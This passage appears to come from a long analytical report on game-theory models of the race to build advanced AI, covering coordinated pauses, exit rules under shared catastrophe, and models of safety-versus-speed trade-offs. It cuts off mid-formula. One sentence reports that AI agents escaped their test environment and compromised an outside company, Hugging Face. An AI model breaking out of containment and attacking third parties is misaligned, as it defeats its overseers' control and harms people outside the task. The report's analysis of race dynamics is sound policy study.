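| 5 | 1/5 | 4*c* |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9*c* |

A joint pause therefore becomes harder with each new competitor whose cooperation it needs, even if that competitor is no less trustworthy than the others and the danger is the same.

This general pattern is open to dispute, and the exact figures are even less certain. Van Damme and Carlsson compared their method with three other theories of how players choose between equilibria, and all four agree for two players but not for more. For five companies, the required gain is about 2.6*c* under Harsanyi and Selten's theory and 15*c* under Güth and Kalkofen's, which treats each rival's choice as an independent coin toss. Under another of Güth's theories, it is *c* for any number of companies.

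A pause is much more fragile when companies disagree slightly about the danger than when each occasionally lapses for reasons of its own. The calculation above covers the first case, in which companies are unsure about a danger they all share. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider the second, using hunters who know the value of the stag but may each come across a tempting hare. If each of five companies had an independent 5 percent chance of meeting a temptation it could not resist, a company would be 81 percent confident that the other four would hold back. A joint pause could then last even if *B* were only about a quarter of *c*, although racing together would still be an equilibrium.

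### Why public signals have extra force

A public warning affects a company's estimate of the danger, and it also affects what the company expects others to do. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, separate the two effects in a model where each person chooses a number. She wants it to be close to the truth and close to the numbers other people choose. She has a public signal that everyone sees and a private one that only she sees. If *r* is the weight she gives to matching the others, and α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals, the weight she puts on the public signal is:

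α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

If the signals are equally precise and she cares only about the truth, she gives each a weight of one half. If she instead cares equally about the truth and about matching the others, she gives the public signal two-thirds and the private one a third.

Suppose that a public report puts the danger at 4 on some scale, while a company's own equally accurate tests put it at 7. The company's best estimate is 5.5. It expects the other companies' average estimate to be 4.75, because they have seen the report but not its test results. It expects them to predict an average of about 4.4, and each further round of predicting others' predictions brings the figure closer to 4. If the company cares equally about the truth and about matching the others, it will act as though the danger were 5.

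Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising as evidence from outside finance. Super Bowl commercials are unusually expensive per viewer, and the companies that buy them tend to sell products that people want partly because others use them, such as Apple's Macintosh, rather than products such as batteries. The pattern fits the theory, but Chwe had to judge himself which products belonged in which group.

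Because everyone relies heavily on a public signal, an error in it misleads everyone at once. In the model, making the public signal more precise can even leave people worse off on average, though the model's formula implies that this happens only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones.

A very precise public signal also makes more than one equilibrium possible. If all companies learned the danger from the same reliable report, they would nearly have common knowledge of it, and either a joint pause or a joint race could again result. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) acknowledges the criticism that market prices can have this effect because everyone can see them. A trusted public assessment of the danger could therefore make a pause possible but would not guarantee it.

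Private assurances between companies are less useful, because even a lab that intends to race has a reason to sound willing to pause. Morris and Shin show in their survey that complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium in this situation, although some partly informative talk may still help. Both players could report what they had observed and reach the better outcome only if neither benefited from misleading the other.

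### Free-riding and the limits of the method

These results depend on what economists call *strategic complementarity*, which here means that pausing becomes more attractive, or at least no less attractive, as more of the others pause. The calculation for *n* companies meets this condition because a single racer is enough to destroy the safety that the others are trying to create, so no company can race and still benefit from that safety.

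Now suppose that safety requires only three of five companies to pause. It is worth 4 to every company, including those that race, and pausing costs a company 1 in lost business. The gain from pausing then depends on how many others pause:

| Others who pause | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from pausing rather than racing | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |

A company wants to pause only if exactly two others do, because only then does its choice decide the outcome. If more pause, it prefers to *free-ride*, which means getting the safety without pausing itself, so all five pausing is not an equilibrium. All five racing is an equilibrium, and so is any arrangement in which three pause and two race. Each company would rather be one of the two that race, since they get 4 while the three that pause get 3. Reassuring a company that others will pause can now make it less willing to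 pause.

A bank run also violates the strict condition. Once so many depositors have withdrawn that the bank is empty, each additional runner lowers the chance of being paid, which makes running less attractive. But Goldstein and Pauzner, whose work Morris and Shin describe, proved that their version of the bank run still has a single equilibrium. Their proof relies on a weaker condition, that a depositor's preference changes only once, from running to waiting, as more people wait. The free-riding example fails this condition too, because the preference there changes twice, from racing to pausing and back.

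Van Damme and Carlsson note that paying for a shared good is a stag hunt only if those who don't contribute can be excluded from it. If enough AI companies pause to prevent a catastrophe, those that keep racing benefit too, so whether the stag hunt applies depends on how many must pause. If the danger comes from the most capable system anyone has built, every company able to advance the frontier has to pause. A company further behind can continue for a while without adding to that danger, and catch up while the leaders wait.

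Free-riding also removes the extra weight people give to public signals. Morris and Shin show that when people want to act differently from one another, they rely more on their private information. If the two signals are equally precise and each person does half a unit less for every extra unit she expects from the others, the public signal gets a weight of 40 percent instead of 50.

Abreu and Brunnermeier explain that the method does not fit their model of bubbles either. One reason is that each trader wants to sell before the others rather than with them. Another is that traders learn from the bubble's survival. Suppose a trader is deciding whether to sell today. If the others sell as soon as they discover the bubble, its survival means that few have discovered it, so it must be young and she can wait. If the others have been waiting until today to sell, she cannot infer that it is young,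 and she has more reason to sell. Earlier selling by others thus makes her less willing to sell, which is the opposite of strategic complementarity. Small differences in information also matter less in their model, since they allow only a small bubble, whereas in a global game even the smallest private errors rule out one of two equilibria.

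## Theory: when leaving does not protect the one who leaves

Riding a bubble makes sense only if a trader who sells in time escapes the crash. Stopping early does not protect an AI company from every kind of crash, so how well the bubble explains the AI race depends on which kind the participants fear.

### Three kinds of crash

A fall in AI share prices fits the bubble models well, and it could cause large losses. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on the AI boom in July 2026, and a third of American wealth was in the same shares.

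A government could also force AI companies to stop, but the United States has not. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). A shareholder who expects a forced stop has a reason to sell beforehand, because it would cut future profits. A company may instead have a reason to speed up. If the government freezes everyone's research on a known date, the company furthest ahead keeps its lead and one that stopped early stays behind. This changes if the government also makes companies withdraw systems above a certain level. Some companies might welcome a stop that also bound their rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing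 AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

A shared disaster harms everyone, including companies that left the race. A company that fears such a disaster also worries that the others will carry on, whereas a trader worries that the others will sell before her.

| | AI share prices fall | Government stops the race | Shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor who has left | escapes | escapes | suffers it |
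| Company that has left | saves what it would have spent | stays behind its rivals | suffers it |
| When others leave | crash comes sooner | no direct effect | disaster usually becomes less likely |

### The changed exit rule

The rule for selling a share needs only one change to cover a shared disaster. Let *G* be what an actor gains per year by staying in the race rather than leaving, and *L* what it would lose in the disaster. The hazard rate is *h* if it stays and *h*′ if it leaves. Over a short time Δ, staying earns *G*Δ more than leaving, but the expected loss is *hL*Δ instead of *h*′*L*Δ. The actor should therefore stay as long as:

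*G* > (*h* − *h*′) × *L*

A trader who has sold has nothing left to lose, so her *h*′ is zero and the formula becomes the original rule for selling. In a shared disaster, only the part of the hazard that leaving would remove counts as a reason to leave.

Suppose a disaster would cost a company 100, the chance of disaster is 5 percent a year, and staying in the race earns the company 2 a year. If the company could escape the disaster by leaving, as a trader can, it would save an expected 5 a year, more than the 2 it would give up, so it should leave. But if the disaster would hit the company even after it left, and its exit lowers the chance only to 4.9 percent, leaving saves an expected 0.1 a year and the company stays. If its exit makes its only rival stop too, and the chance falls to zero, leaving saves an expected 5 a year and the company leaves.

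The company doesn't have to be certain that its rival will follow. If it thinks the probability of that is *q*, leaving saves 5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 2 when *q* is above about 39 percent. The real threshold could be lower, because a rival that stops also takes less of the company's business.

Company heads can believe their own warnings and still keep building, because believing in the danger is not enough reason to leave when leaving would barely reduce it. If leaving always removes a fiftieth of the hazard, as in the example, the company does better to stay until the hazard rate reaches 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within twelve months.

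Greater danger from rivals can weaken the case for leaving, because the company has less future value to protect. A company that earns 10 a year and discounts at 5 percent is worth 100 when the hazard is 5 percent, but only 40 when it is 20 percent. If its exit removes 0.1 percentage points of hazard in both cases, leaving saves it 0.1 a year in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the extreme case, in which leaving does not reduce the danger at all. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. The player who deploys can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −14. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same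 catastrophe, and can expect −20. Deploying is better by 6, and would be even if each player stood to lose 1,000, because the loss lowers both payoffs equally. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to attack.

The harm from ruin cancels out only if, when one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan also assumes that systems become safer with more research time. If one player's waiting gave both players more research time, it would make ruin less likely, and the harm would no longer cancel out.

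In Gan's model, leaving helps somewhat. Three labs each contribute a third of the hazard when they go at the same speed, and together they face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the period in which AI overtakes the best human experts. If one lab cuts its research on new capabilities almost to zero, its rivals reduce the share of computing they spend on such research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The same restriction on all three would cut it to 6 percent. Gan's formula would still give about 61 percent if the rivals had not slowed at all, so most of the benefit of acting alone comes from removing the lab's own third of the hazard. The 75 percent comes from a scenario, not a measurement, but the comparison shows how much the benefit of leaving depends on whether the dangers from different labs add up.

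### Who can change the hazard

A small shareholder cannot change the hazard by selling. Selling protects her from a fall in share prices, so the original rule applies to that risk. But the risk of extinction gives her no reason to prefer other shares, because extinction would make them all worthless. That risk cancels out of her choice, much as ruin does in Tan's model. She also cannot profit from extinction by selling AI shares short, because nobody would be alive to pay her or to spend the money.

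Fear of extinction could still affect financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people save less when they expect extinction, which should raise real interest rates. An investor could bet on that rise, but she would profit only if other investors came to share her fear while there was still time to spend the money.

A large funder may have more influence, depending on whether someone else would replace it. Suppose its withdrawal would slow a company enough to cut the hazard from 5 to 4 percent, but there is an 80 percent chance that another investor would step in. The expected cut is then 0.2 percentage points. With a loss of 100, leaving saves the funder an expected 0.2 a year, so it stays if it gains 2 a year by doing so. Its withdrawal would matter more after a fall in share prices, when replacements are harder to find. But a large funder finds it harder than a small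 shareholder to escape such a fall, because selling a big stake pushes the price down.

For a company behind the leader, the effect of leaving depends on where the danger comes from. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained competitor. Suppose a company's technology is half as strong as its only rival's, and the odds of winning depend on the square of strength. The company then has a 20 percent chance of winning. If it loosens its safety restrictions to match its rival, that chance rises to 50 percent and the danger stays the same, so its restraint lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In Gan's model, the same restraint would reduce the danger. Even in Polborn's setting, dropping out could help if the leader then felt less pressure and slowed down, but in his main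 model all the players choose at the same time, so the leader cannot respond.

The leader's exit has the largest direct effect if the danger comes from the most capable system. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing, though he does not himself favor slowing AI's self-improvement. The pause would last only until another lab caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a two-country model to estimate that a rival six months behind would need about twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. At first, 81 percent of the rival's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but fewer of these are left to learn from as the gap closes.

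A pause by the leader might not remove the danger even while it lasts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that systems already too advanced for existing safety methods stay dangerous until those methods catch up. In their earlier model, the danger came only from further development, so stopping development ended it. Suppose that a pause cuts the leader's hazard from 5 to 2 percent for one year. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the pause reduces the expected loss by 3, but the leader gives up the 2 it would have earned by continuing. The pause is worthwhile only if the leader loses less than 1 from falling behind afterward.

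Some companies argue that leaving would increase the danger. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates this version to February 2026. If this argument is right, *h*′ is higher than *h* in the exit rule, and the company should stay even if it gains nothing else by doing so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if other frontier labs verifiably did the same.

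Tan calls the extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, and it would lose 100 in the event of ruin, the premium is 10. In the earlier example, this is enough to cover the cost of deployment. The premium grows with the size of the loss, so the player who fears disaster most has the strongest reason to race. But two rivals cannot both be the safer one, and each has a commercial reason to think it is. Tan notes that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have all justified their work in roughly this way.

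An employee's decision depends heavily on whose losses she counts. Suppose she earns $500,000 a year more by staying, and her resignation would lower the hazard by 0.001 percentage points a year. If she counts only her own life and values it at $10 million, that reduction is worth $100 a year to her. If she counts the lives of all eight billion people equally, the 80,000 expected deaths a year that leaving would prevent far outweigh the salary. However, if her safety work at the company lowers the hazard by the same amount, she has an equally strong reason to stay. Nobody can measure such a small effect, and she may not know whether it is positive or negative. A company head who cares about more than the company's losses faces the same uncertainty.

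### Public warnings and lost positions

Warnings about AI are public, whereas Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders each learn of the bubble privately. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In their model, a bubble would not grow if all the traders knew publicly when it had started. The AI race has continued despite public warnings, so the companies' behavior does not depend on each thinking that its rivals have missed the danger.

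Labs may still hide their test results and the level of danger at which they would stop, so a lab could plan to stop at the last safe moment without knowing when its rivals will. But stopping just before its rivals would not protect it from a disaster they went on to cause. It therefore lacks the trader's main reason for trying to leave slightly early.

Returning is also harder for a company than for a trader. A trader who sells because of a false alarm can buy back the next day at a modest cost, while a company that pauses may find its rivals ahead when it resumes. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) qualifies this: a company's computing power can keep growing during a pause, which speeds up its research afterward. In Gan's scenario, where research capacity doubles every year, a 12-month pause at the start of 18 months of development would delay completion by only about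 five months. But the next advance would still come a full year late, which gives a close rival time to overtake. The calculation also assumes that investors keep paying for new computers during the pause.

A company can lose much less by pausing only part of its work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026 after its AI agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra early the next month, Axios reported.

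## Theory: single-decision models of the AI race

In the simplest models of the AI race, each competitor decides once how fast or how carefully to proceed and cannot change that decision after seeing what the others do. These models leave out a lot, but they make it easier to see how the choice depends on the number of competitors, the prize and the possible loss.

### How teams trade safety for speed

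*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced an early model that researchers still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losers as a disaster.

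Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when:

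*s* = μ / (*en*)

Safety falls as enmity and the number of teams rise. Safety is higher when μ is large, because cutting corners then does little to make up for a lack of capability.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just over Δ lower. The second team's expected utility would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To deter the second team from overtaking, the leader must limit *s* to Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

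With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest. AI companies publish test results for their models, so they are closer to the last column, where the danger comes from a narrow lead.

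Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

No team in this model can decline to build. The model therefore explains why competitors take too few precautions, but not why a company that fears disaster would enter the race.

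### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it, but all the firms keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part.

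An example with invented numbers shows how a market can get into this state. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 200 in a doom outcome, including those outside the race. With three firms racing, AGI has a 30 percent chance of ending in doom, so reaching it is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10. A fourth firm would raise the chance of doom to 34 percent, which makes reaching AGI worth −2. The fourth firm still enters, because its expected loss is 60 if it stays out and only 51.5 if it enters with a one in four chance of winning. None of the four then gains by leaving.

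Whether entering is the better choice depends on how much danger the newcomer adds. If its entry raised the chance of doom to 40 percent, it could expect to lose 65 and would do better to stay out.

In Gan's model, too, competition makes each lab less willing to wait. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, but it bears only part of the danger it adds. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if the delay lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing against one rival would require a reduction of 5 points, rising to 8.3 with two rivals and 10.6 with three. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The figure for three labs is an assumption, but the model does imply that the chance rises with the number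 of labs.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to release AI too early or too late. They may release it too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long, because each would rather learn from its rivals' experiments than run its own.

The models disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of firms and the size of the prize compared with the rest of a firm's value. With two firms, the rival always slows. With three, the other two slow if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up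 if it is less. With four, the threshold is eight times.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, put both readings of the race into a single formula in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

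If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the cost *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, this happens when *c* is above 24. But if the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost whether or not the other country accelerates too, so accelerating is better however large *c* is.

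Abraham and colleagues also let countries earn money from AI before AGI arrives, and this revenue can bring the dilemma back. Suppose *c* is 30, so that accelerating alone leaves a country a net 6 worse off when AGI arrives, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. Countries will then have nine years of earlier earnings on average. If accelerating brings in just 0.7 more per year than the normal pace, it is again the better choice, even against a rival that holds back.

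*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses the probability of doom, *p*, to locate the switch. Let *W* be what a country or company gains by winning with a safe AI and *D* what it loses in doom, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. If its rival has paused, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is therefore the better reply when:

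*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That is correct only if *W* is at least as large as *D*. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, since a rival that has paused cannot win.

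Above the threshold, a joint pause is an equilibrium, but so is a joint race. The essay assumes that both sides have an equal chance of winning and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Under those assumptions, a company should pause if it thinks the probability of its rival pausing is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). When *D* is nine times *W*, this gives:

| Chance of doom | Type of game | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
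|---|---|---|
| 5% | prisoner's dilemma | no level is enough |
| 12% | stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | stag hunt | 44% |
| 30% | stag hunt | 26% |

Just above the threshold, then, a lab will pause only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. The earlier argument about small private errors also applies here. If two labs estimate the danger separately and with slight errors, they will pause only when pausing is the better choice for a lab whose rival is equally likely to pause or not. Pausing becomes the better choice when the danger reaches about 18 percent, well above the 10 percent at which a joint pause first becomes an equilibrium.

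Fear of losing does not change the type of game, but it raises the confidence needed to pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20 percent chance of doom would rise from 44 to 62 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Such officials could still prefer a joint pause, but they would need more reassurance before agreeing to one.

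### What a company has to lose

The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent make sense for somebody who cares about human survival, but a company that counts only profit cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose it would be worth 100 if nobody built the dangerous system and 1,000 if it won the race. Its *W* is 900 and its *D* is 100, so it would build against a paused rival unless the chance of doom exceeded 90 percent. A large company with other businesses, worth 1,000 without the system and 1,900 with it, would have a threshold of 47 percent. *D* is what the company would be worth without the race, which for a young AI company may be far below its current market value because investors are already paying for the chance that it wins.

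According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. That is high enough to make the race a stag hunt if they consider doom more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but far too low if they act only for their shareholders. The same person can therefore sincerely favor a joint pause while running a company whose financial incentives favor racing.

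Personal motives don't always favor caution either. One commenter on the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* very large. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops this view, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people alive today, it concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. It also finds that the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly, so a large *W* doesn't always rule out a pause.

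The threshold formula treats a pause as giving up the prize forever. If a pause only postpones the prize, even a company that counts nothing but profit may want one. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the company has nothing else to lose, and a joint pause of a year would cut the chance of doom from 10 to 5 percent. If a year's delay lowers the value of the prize by 3 percent and each of two companies has an equal chance of winning, the payoffs are:

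- 45 each if both race now
- about 46 each if both pause for a year and then race
- 90 for a company that races alone, and nothing for its rival

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would gain slightly from a rule that made them wait, but neither would wait voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, because common rules reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety to keep up.

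### "Better us than them"

As noted earlier, several company heads justify their work by saying that their own company would build the technology more safely than a rival. Suppose a company thinks its own AI would have a 10 percent chance of ending in doom and its only rival's a 30 percent chance. If it stays out, the risk is 30 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk is the average of the two, 20 percent, so on these numbers it should join.

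The calculation assumes that the company's entry doesn't change either company's behavior. If the added competition makes both hurry and raises each risk by 15 points, the company's AI has a 25 percent chance of causing doom and its rival's has a 45 percent chance. The average is 35 percent, up from the rival's original 30 percent, so joining has made the world more dangerous, even though the company is still much safer than its rival.

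In general, joining lowers the risk only if the added competition raises it by less than the company's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage. Here the limit is 0.5 × 20, or 10 percentage points. If the company had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the limit would be 4 points. If it had overestimated its own safety and its AI carried a 20 percent risk, the limit would be 5 points even with equal odds.

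Nobody has measured how much danger a new competitor adds. In Gan's scenario, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, which would outweigh any plausible safety advantage, but that figure depends on the scenario's assumptions. A careful entrant might also slow the others down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project improves the outcome in some circumstances. To have the same effect, a private company would have to convince its rivals that it would stay cautious even when caution put it at a disadvantage.

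Too many companies also join because of this argument. If two equally safe companies each believe that their own risk is 10 percent and the other's is 30 percent, both will join. If the true risk from either company alone is 20 percent, the two together create a risk of 35 percent.

A company can have reason to join the race even when it knows that joining raises the risk. In the example, joining adds 5 percentage points to the chance of doom and gives the company a 37.5 percent chance of winning safely. Leaving aside any harm from losing, the company gains by joining if *D* is less than 7.5 times *W*. A company head who thought doom nine times as bad as winning is good would stay out, while a company that counted only profit would join. "Better us than them" may be a sincere belief about safety, but a company that wanted the prize would have a reason to join without believing it.

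### The case against racing and the best reply

*Against racing to AGI* focuses on countries. It accepts most of what advocates of racing believe, including that others may race and that AGI could come soon, but argues that racing would still be against a country's own interests. Technical work on keeping AI under control would not prevent other dangers of a race, such as a preventive war by the losing side, misuse by whoever controls the technology, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Racing also harms the technical work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a country that cannot risk stopping.

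Winning may also bring less than advocates of racing expect. A small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centers where it runs. If AI improved itself fast enough to produce a large lead, the winner would be more likely to lose control of the AI.

The paper illustrates these points by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Initially, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

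| Change | Effect on a country's choice |
|---|---|
| Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the dangers | none, since 1 is still better than 0 |
| Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because domination is doubtful | racing and restraint are equally good against a restrained rival |
| Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation | restraint is better against a restrained rival, so the game is a stag hunt |

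The numbers show only the order of preference, and the last change has the most effect. The paper could have argued more directly that many of the dangers it describes would also threaten a country that raced alone, and so should lower the payoff from racing alone too. Lowering that payoff can by itself turn the game into a stag hunt, as the doom threshold shows.

The best reply comes from Tan, who argues that once a country's rival is racing, the shared disaster counts equally against racing and restraint, so it doesn't affect the country's choice. Tan says the RAND model describes the period before a race, when both sides can still choose, whereas today each side has to take its rival's acceleration as given. Even the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* support this reply, because a country whose rival is racing gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint.

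The paper takes no position on what to do about an opponent certain to race, because it considers that case unrealistic. It argues that a country's restraint makes its opponent less likely to race, and that no race to AGI was under way in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between leading labs. The second reason is weaker for companies in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against continuing to scale at maximum speed.

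But the reply can hold even if the rival might pause. With a 20 percent chance of doom and *D* at nine times *W*, racing is the better choice for anyone who thinks the rival has less than a 44 percent chance of pausing. To refute the reply, opponents of racing would have to show that restraint can raise that chance above this level, not just that it can make a pause more likely.

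## Theory: races in which rivals watch each other and can stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, unlike the single-decision models, a firm can stop, let its rival see that it has stopped, and wait for the rival to respond. A firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can never start again, while firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down, pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh use both models to study when firms that care only about profit would hold back without being forced to.

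### Why perfect observation caps the race

In the first model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the hazard rate depends on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

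Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it keeps its present profit for good. If it continues for a short time Δ, its profit rises permanently by a fraction *u*Δ, where *u* is the proportional gain from advancing. But there is also a probability *h*Δ that a disaster destroys all its future profit. The firm should therefore continue as long as:

*u* > *h*

The discount rate doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the loss are fractions of the same future income. If another month's work could raise a firm's profits by 3 percent, the firm should do the work if the chance of disaster that month is 2 percent, and stop if it is 4 percent.

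When firms can see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond the point at which *u* equals *h* for two firms that are level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this, find itself alone at a point where advancing is no longer worthwhile, and stop too. In terms of the earlier exit rule, its own exit removes the whole hazard, so stopping is worth more than racing on. The two firms are in something like a stag hunt, but racing together is no longer an equilibrium, because either firm can end the race by stopping first. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop in turn.

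This cap can still be far too high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. If the rates are read as yearly, advancing when the firms are level raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year through a better product and by another 50 percent through customers taken from its rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 percent a year. It reaches the cap of 0.8 after about three and a half years, and by then there is a 78 percent chance that a disaster has happened.

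If the firms could make a binding agreement to stop together, they would ignore the customers they take from each other, since those gains cancel out. They would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Without such an agreement, the race still ends because the firms observe each other perfectly, but they compete for too long. In every equilibrium, the leading technology reaches between 1.9 and 3.5 years of development.

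### When news of a stop travels slowly

A company can halt a training program without its rivals knowing, and they may not believe it if it announces that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a *detection lag*, a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If the expected lag is too long, a firm never gains by stopping alone. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and if firms follow it, disaster is certain eventually. Slow detection doesn't make this outcome inevitable, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

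The longest average lag at which stopping first still pays is easy to calculate if the rates are constant. Let *v* be the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit, and ρ the discount rate. The limit is:

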